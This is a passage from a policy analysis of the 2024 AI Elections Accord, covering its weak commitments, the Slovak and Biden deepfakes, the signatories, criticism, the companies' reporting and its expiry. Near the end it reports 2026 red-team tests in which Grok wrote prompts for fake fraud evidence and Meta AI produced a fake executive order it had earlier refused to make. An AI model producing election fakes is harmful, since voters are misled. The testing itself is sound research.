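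Some of the goals are also stronger than the commitments meant to serve them. Under "responsive protection", the companies aimed for "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents, but the matching fourth commitment has no deadline and no reference to speed. Under "evaluation", they aimed to work together to learn from the year's incidents, but none of the eight commitments requires a joint review. The prevention goal covers "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" reasonable precautions, so a company could pursue it through research alone.

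### No ban and no enforcement

The fourth commitment suggests publishing policies and adding context so that viewers know AI was involved, but the companies did not promise to remove or ban deceptive fakes. Platforms would also take care to protect educational, documentary, artistic, satirical and political expression. Protecting satire makes sense because parodies often imitate real politicians. But "political expression" is much broader and could describe almost anything a campaign publishes, including a deceptive advertisement.

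Nick Clegg of Meta defended the lack of a common rule. He told O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant to put everybody in a "straitjacket". He also argued that companies could not deal with a new technology by playing "whack-a-mole" with everything that might mislead someone.

Clegg's argument was reasonable for content rules, since LinkedIn and TikTok have different users and different kinds of posts, and companies could still be stricter than the accord. Microsoft announced on the day of the launch that it would remove deceptive AI election content from LinkedIn and its gaming network and set up an appeals process. Its later policy prohibited making or spreading such content, in wording largely taken from the accord. But the differences between platforms do not explain why the companies set no common standards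 for reporting. They could have kept separate content policies and still agreed to publish the same figures, such as how many fakes they had found and how long they took to respond.

O'Brien and Swenson offered another explanation, which was that vague, non-binding promises had probably helped to win over such a varied group of companies. This was their inference, and no signatory is known to have confirmed it. It is consistent with X's decision to sign. X's owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams and called himself a "free speech absolutist", and the company could sign without agreeing to remove anything. The range of signatories also made uniform duties difficult, since Arm designs chips and McAfee sells security software. According to the conference's announcement, the commitments applied only where they were relevant to a company's services.

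Bond noted that the accord had no means of enforcement. The companies made their commitments only "through 2024", so these expired in December and did not cover Germany's federal election in February 2025. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* instead described the "one-year term" as ending that February.

### The terms applied to the two fakes

The Slovak clip would have met the definition because it used AI-generated audio to fake a candidate's voice, and many people shared it as real despite the poor sound. The tool used to make it remains unknown, so nobody can say whether a signatory could have stopped its maker. If the maker ran an open model on a private computer, the model's developer could not have blocked the request or even known about it.

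Signatories controlled the platforms where the clip gained most of its known audience. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and TikTok signed the accord itself. Under the third and fourth commitments, they would have had to try to detect the clip and respond appropriately. The accord suggests labeling as one response, and Facebook had labeled the clip, so Meta could have argued that its handling of the clip in 2023 already met the terms, even though Marček's copy stayed online.

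The accord did cover fake audio, which Meta's policy on manipulated media had not. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a collection of the signatories' own reports up to September, Meta wrote that it now required users to disclose realistic-sounding audio that had been digitally created or altered. Users would not disclose a fake if they meant to deceive voters or believed the clip was real, so Meta would still have needed fact-checkers or its own detection tools to find it.

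Harabin posted the clip on Telegram before it reached Facebook. No signatory controlled Telegram, which was not among the original twenty companies or the 27 later listed on the AI Elections Accord page. The third and fourth commitments covered only content intended for public distribution, which excluded the chain emails and would also have excluded private messages, even on services that a signatory owned.

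The robocall also fits the definition, since it faked a candidate's voice. In this case a signatory, ElevenLabs, did make the tool. Under the accord, it would have had to assess how people might misuse its voice cloning and work towards adding machine-readable labels to the audio. Labels would not have helped the voters who answered the phone. A call transmits only sound, so any record attached to the file would have been lost. A watermark might have survived, but an ordinary phone could not have read it.

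Blocking the clone of Biden's voice would have been more useful, because it could have stopped the magician that Saturday morning, although he might have tried another company's software. In the *Progress Update*, ElevenLabs reported that it prohibited users from impersonating candidates and was expanding its automated tools to prevent clones of major political figures. It also said it could trace audio to the account that generated it, and such tracing might have led investigators to the magician sooner. The accord's goal of prevention encouraged these measures, but its commitments did not require them.

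After the magician sent Kramer the file, Kramer relied on Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo to deliver the call. None of the three signed the accord, and the later list of 27 signatories includes no telephone carrier. Even if Lingo had signed, the promises to detect and address fakes would not have covered its calls, because they applied only to online platforms.

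## The announcement on 16 February 2024 and what came of it

### The launch in Munich

Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced the accord in Munich, with several politicians sitting with them. Twelve other companies also signed it. The Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024) quotes four of the politicians and seven of the executives.

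The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, found it "particularly encouraging" that the companies accepted they had a role to play. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, was less enthusiastic. She said the Commission would support voluntary action, but "we will insist on full compliance with all the laws", which already included the Digital Services Act.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, said he had heard a willingness to use provenance and watermarking so that voters would recognise a deepfake. This was optimistic, since the accord only committed companies to working towards labels. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of the reasons "why we signed this accord", but only companies signed it. The politicians lent the launch some authority but took on no duties and no role in checking the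 results.

The conference's chairman, Christoph Heusgen, called the accord "a crucial step". Most of the executives talked about protecting voters and working together. Kent Walker of Google was more open about the industry's own interest, saying "digital abuse" must not threaten AI's "generational opportunity" to help economies, health and science.

### Who signed and who did not

The table groups the original twenty signatories by the line of business most relevant to the accord. Some, such as Google and Meta, belong in more than one row.

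| Main role | Companies |
|---|---|
| Makers of AI models and tools | Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| Social platforms | LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok, X |
| Security software | McAfee, Trend Micro |
| Provenance technology | Adobe, Truepic |
| Chip design | Arm |

O'Brien and Swenson counted X's participation among the biggest surprises because Musk had cut back moderation and earlier reports had not mentioned the company. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, said it would work with its peers against AI threats "while also protecting free speech".

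ElevenLabs mattered because of its link to the Biden robocall. It offered a public classifier that checks whether a recording came from its own tools. The classifier could have helped identify the Biden recording, but it could not have served as a general test of whether the Slovak clip was genuine, because a negative result rules out only ElevenLabs' software.

Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular image generators, did not sign the accord and did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment. The Munich Security Conference's later list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, does not include it either. People whose requests were refused by a signatory's image generator could therefore try Midjourney, which had not made the accord's commitments.

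### Objections and replies

Some critics objected that the companies had broken similar promises before. In *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), a statement published on the day of the launch, the American advocacy group Free Press said that Meta, Twitter (now X) and YouTube had dropped 17 policies between November 2022 and November 2023. It said they had also laid off more than 40,000 people in total. That figure covers all employees, so it is a poor measure of lost moderators, although Free Press said the cuts to moderation and safety teams were significant. Its lawyer Nora Benavidez said "You can't simply tech around this problem" and wanted more human reviewers, including people who knew the local language and context.

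Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center thought the language "isn't quite as strong as one might have expected" and said her organisation would watch whether the companies followed through. Clegg responded to such complaints by saying that each company needed its own content policies.

The Brennan Center thought the accord's greatest weakness was the lack of any way to measure progress. About half of the signatories had made similar promises to the White House the summer before, and without reports nobody could judge whether they had kept them. The center asked for monthly figures on staff, spending, the amount of AI content removed and how often companies blocked users from making election content. It also criticised Meta and Stability AI for releasing open models, whose use they could not monitor.

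Google and Microsoft answered in May, in CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). David Vorhaus of Google said the company welcomed "external scrutiny". Dave Leichtman of Microsoft said he was confident that the signatories would meet their commitments, and hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election. Neither offered the monthly figures. Outside researchers had trouble producing their own figures, partly because OpenAI's rules barred them from getting around its safeguards without the company's support.

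Better labels would not solve the problem that the New York University researchers had ranked above AI itself, the spread of false content on social media. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who co-founded the Integrity Institute, called the accord a "positive step" but wanted platforms to stop recommending posts mainly for the engagement they attract. None of the eight commitments deals with recommendations, though Meta reported in September that it showed posts lower in users' feeds once fact-checkers had rated them false.

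In his Senate testimony that September, Smith called the accord "one of the important steps" the industry had taken that year, and said no single sector could solve the problem in isolation. This is a fair answer to people who expected the accord to protect elections by itself, but a less convincing defence of how the companies designed it, since they could have invited civil society groups to take part and check their work.

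### What the companies reported

Six more companies had signed by mid-May 2024, and a seventh signed later, bringing the total to twenty-seven. The new signatories were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. None of them ran a large social network or a popular image generator, so they did little to make up for the absence of Midjourney and Telegram.

Warner wrote to the signatories on 14 May to ask what they had done. He had told reporters that month that it was time for AI companies to "show us the beef". In September, the AI Elections Accord site published statements from fourteen signatories.

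The statements give some concrete examples. Google had extended its watermarking to more of its tools, and LinkedIn had begun to display C2PA records. Anthropic had tested its models before elections in several countries and published its method. Microsoft had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries. But these examples describe activity, and none of the fourteen companies said how many deceptive election fakes it had found or removed. LG AI Research mostly described a source-citing assistant for LG group employees, which has little to do with fake depictions of candidates.

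A year after the launch, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the companies had reported with what they had promised. It used the replies to Warner, the September statements and answers to a request the Brennan Center had sent to all 27 signatories in December 2024. It rated each company's reporting on each of the eight commitments as showing that the company had met it, showing that the company had partly met it, or failing to show progress. It left out commitments that did not apply to a company's business, such as content rules for Arm.

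About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but only twelve answered the Brennan Center. The center said that less than half filed a September statement, but fourteen of the twenty-seven did, which is slightly more than half. On average, the companies' reports addressed 66.4 percent of the commitments. Six companies answered all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

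These scores measure the companies' reporting better than their conduct. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the review's appendix, explains that the reviewers accepted the companies' claims without checking them. A company could therefore score well by describing its work in detail or badly by staying silent, and missing reports accounted for 65.5 percent of the lowest ratings. Google's work on public education earned a partial rating in its September statement and a full one in its reply to Warner, because the reply gave specifics such as €25 million for media literacy. The review is good evidence that the companies neglected their promise of transparency, but it doesn't measure how many fakes the accord stopped.

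### AI's effect on the 2024 elections

Forty-eight days before the American vote, Smith told the Senate that AI interference had so far proved "less impactful than many had feared". He had an interest in saying so, but people with less reason to reassure the public reached similar conclusions. In October the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that audiences had treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence. In a 2025 review, the Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, wrote that generative AI had not caused the widespread catastrophic effects some had feared.

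These judgements rest on the absence of a proven example among known cases, not on a measurement of how many votes fakes changed, so they can rule out an obvious disaster more confidently than a small effect in a close race. Romania complicates them, because its Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election over evidence of Russian interference and, according to Just Security, cited the extensive use of AI. This shows that AI played a part in the campaign the court objected to, but not how much it affected the result.

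Some of the most widely seen fakes of the American campaign were made without deepfakes. Smith described one video, from a Russian group, as staged. It showed supposed supporters of Kamala Harris attacking a supposed Trump supporter, and it received at least five million impressions. The accord does not cover scenes performed by actors.

It is hard to give the accord much credit for the mild outcome. The companies' safeguards may have stopped some fakes, but many of the companies had started working on safeguards before February 2024, and nobody has compared what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. Most forecasts of disaster may have been wrong.

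### After the accord expired

The commitments ran only through 2024, and there is no public sign that the companies renewed them. In February 2025 Just Security called for a longer-term successor. Warner (2026) wrote to technology companies again in March 2026, citing the accord and asking for new public commitments before the American midterms. In June, 24 civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which suggests that the commitments were no longer in force. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, interviewed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), said the accord's website had apparently disappeared by August. He knew of no recent reports on the commitments and thought a changed political climate had eased the pressure on companies.

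Companies instead published separate plans. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that OpenAI and Google were still adding watermarks and provenance records to AI images, while Microsoft appeared not to have updated its election commitments. The Brennan Center tested AI tools between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. All six disputed the claims, but half of the answers contained an error or a bad citation. The researchers then asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of fraud. Most refused, but Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, wrote them. Every image, audio or video tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes.

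The researchers repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). Among the accord's signatories, OpenAI's ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A California law began requiring labels on AI images in August, but most chatbots still failed to recognise the images because they did not look for the labels (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

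If the accord had been renewed unchanged, it would not have covered all of these fakes. Its definition could have excluded the test images of a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box and of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. The accord also left out text, which mattered in October 2026, when a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft, both signatories in 2024, repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.
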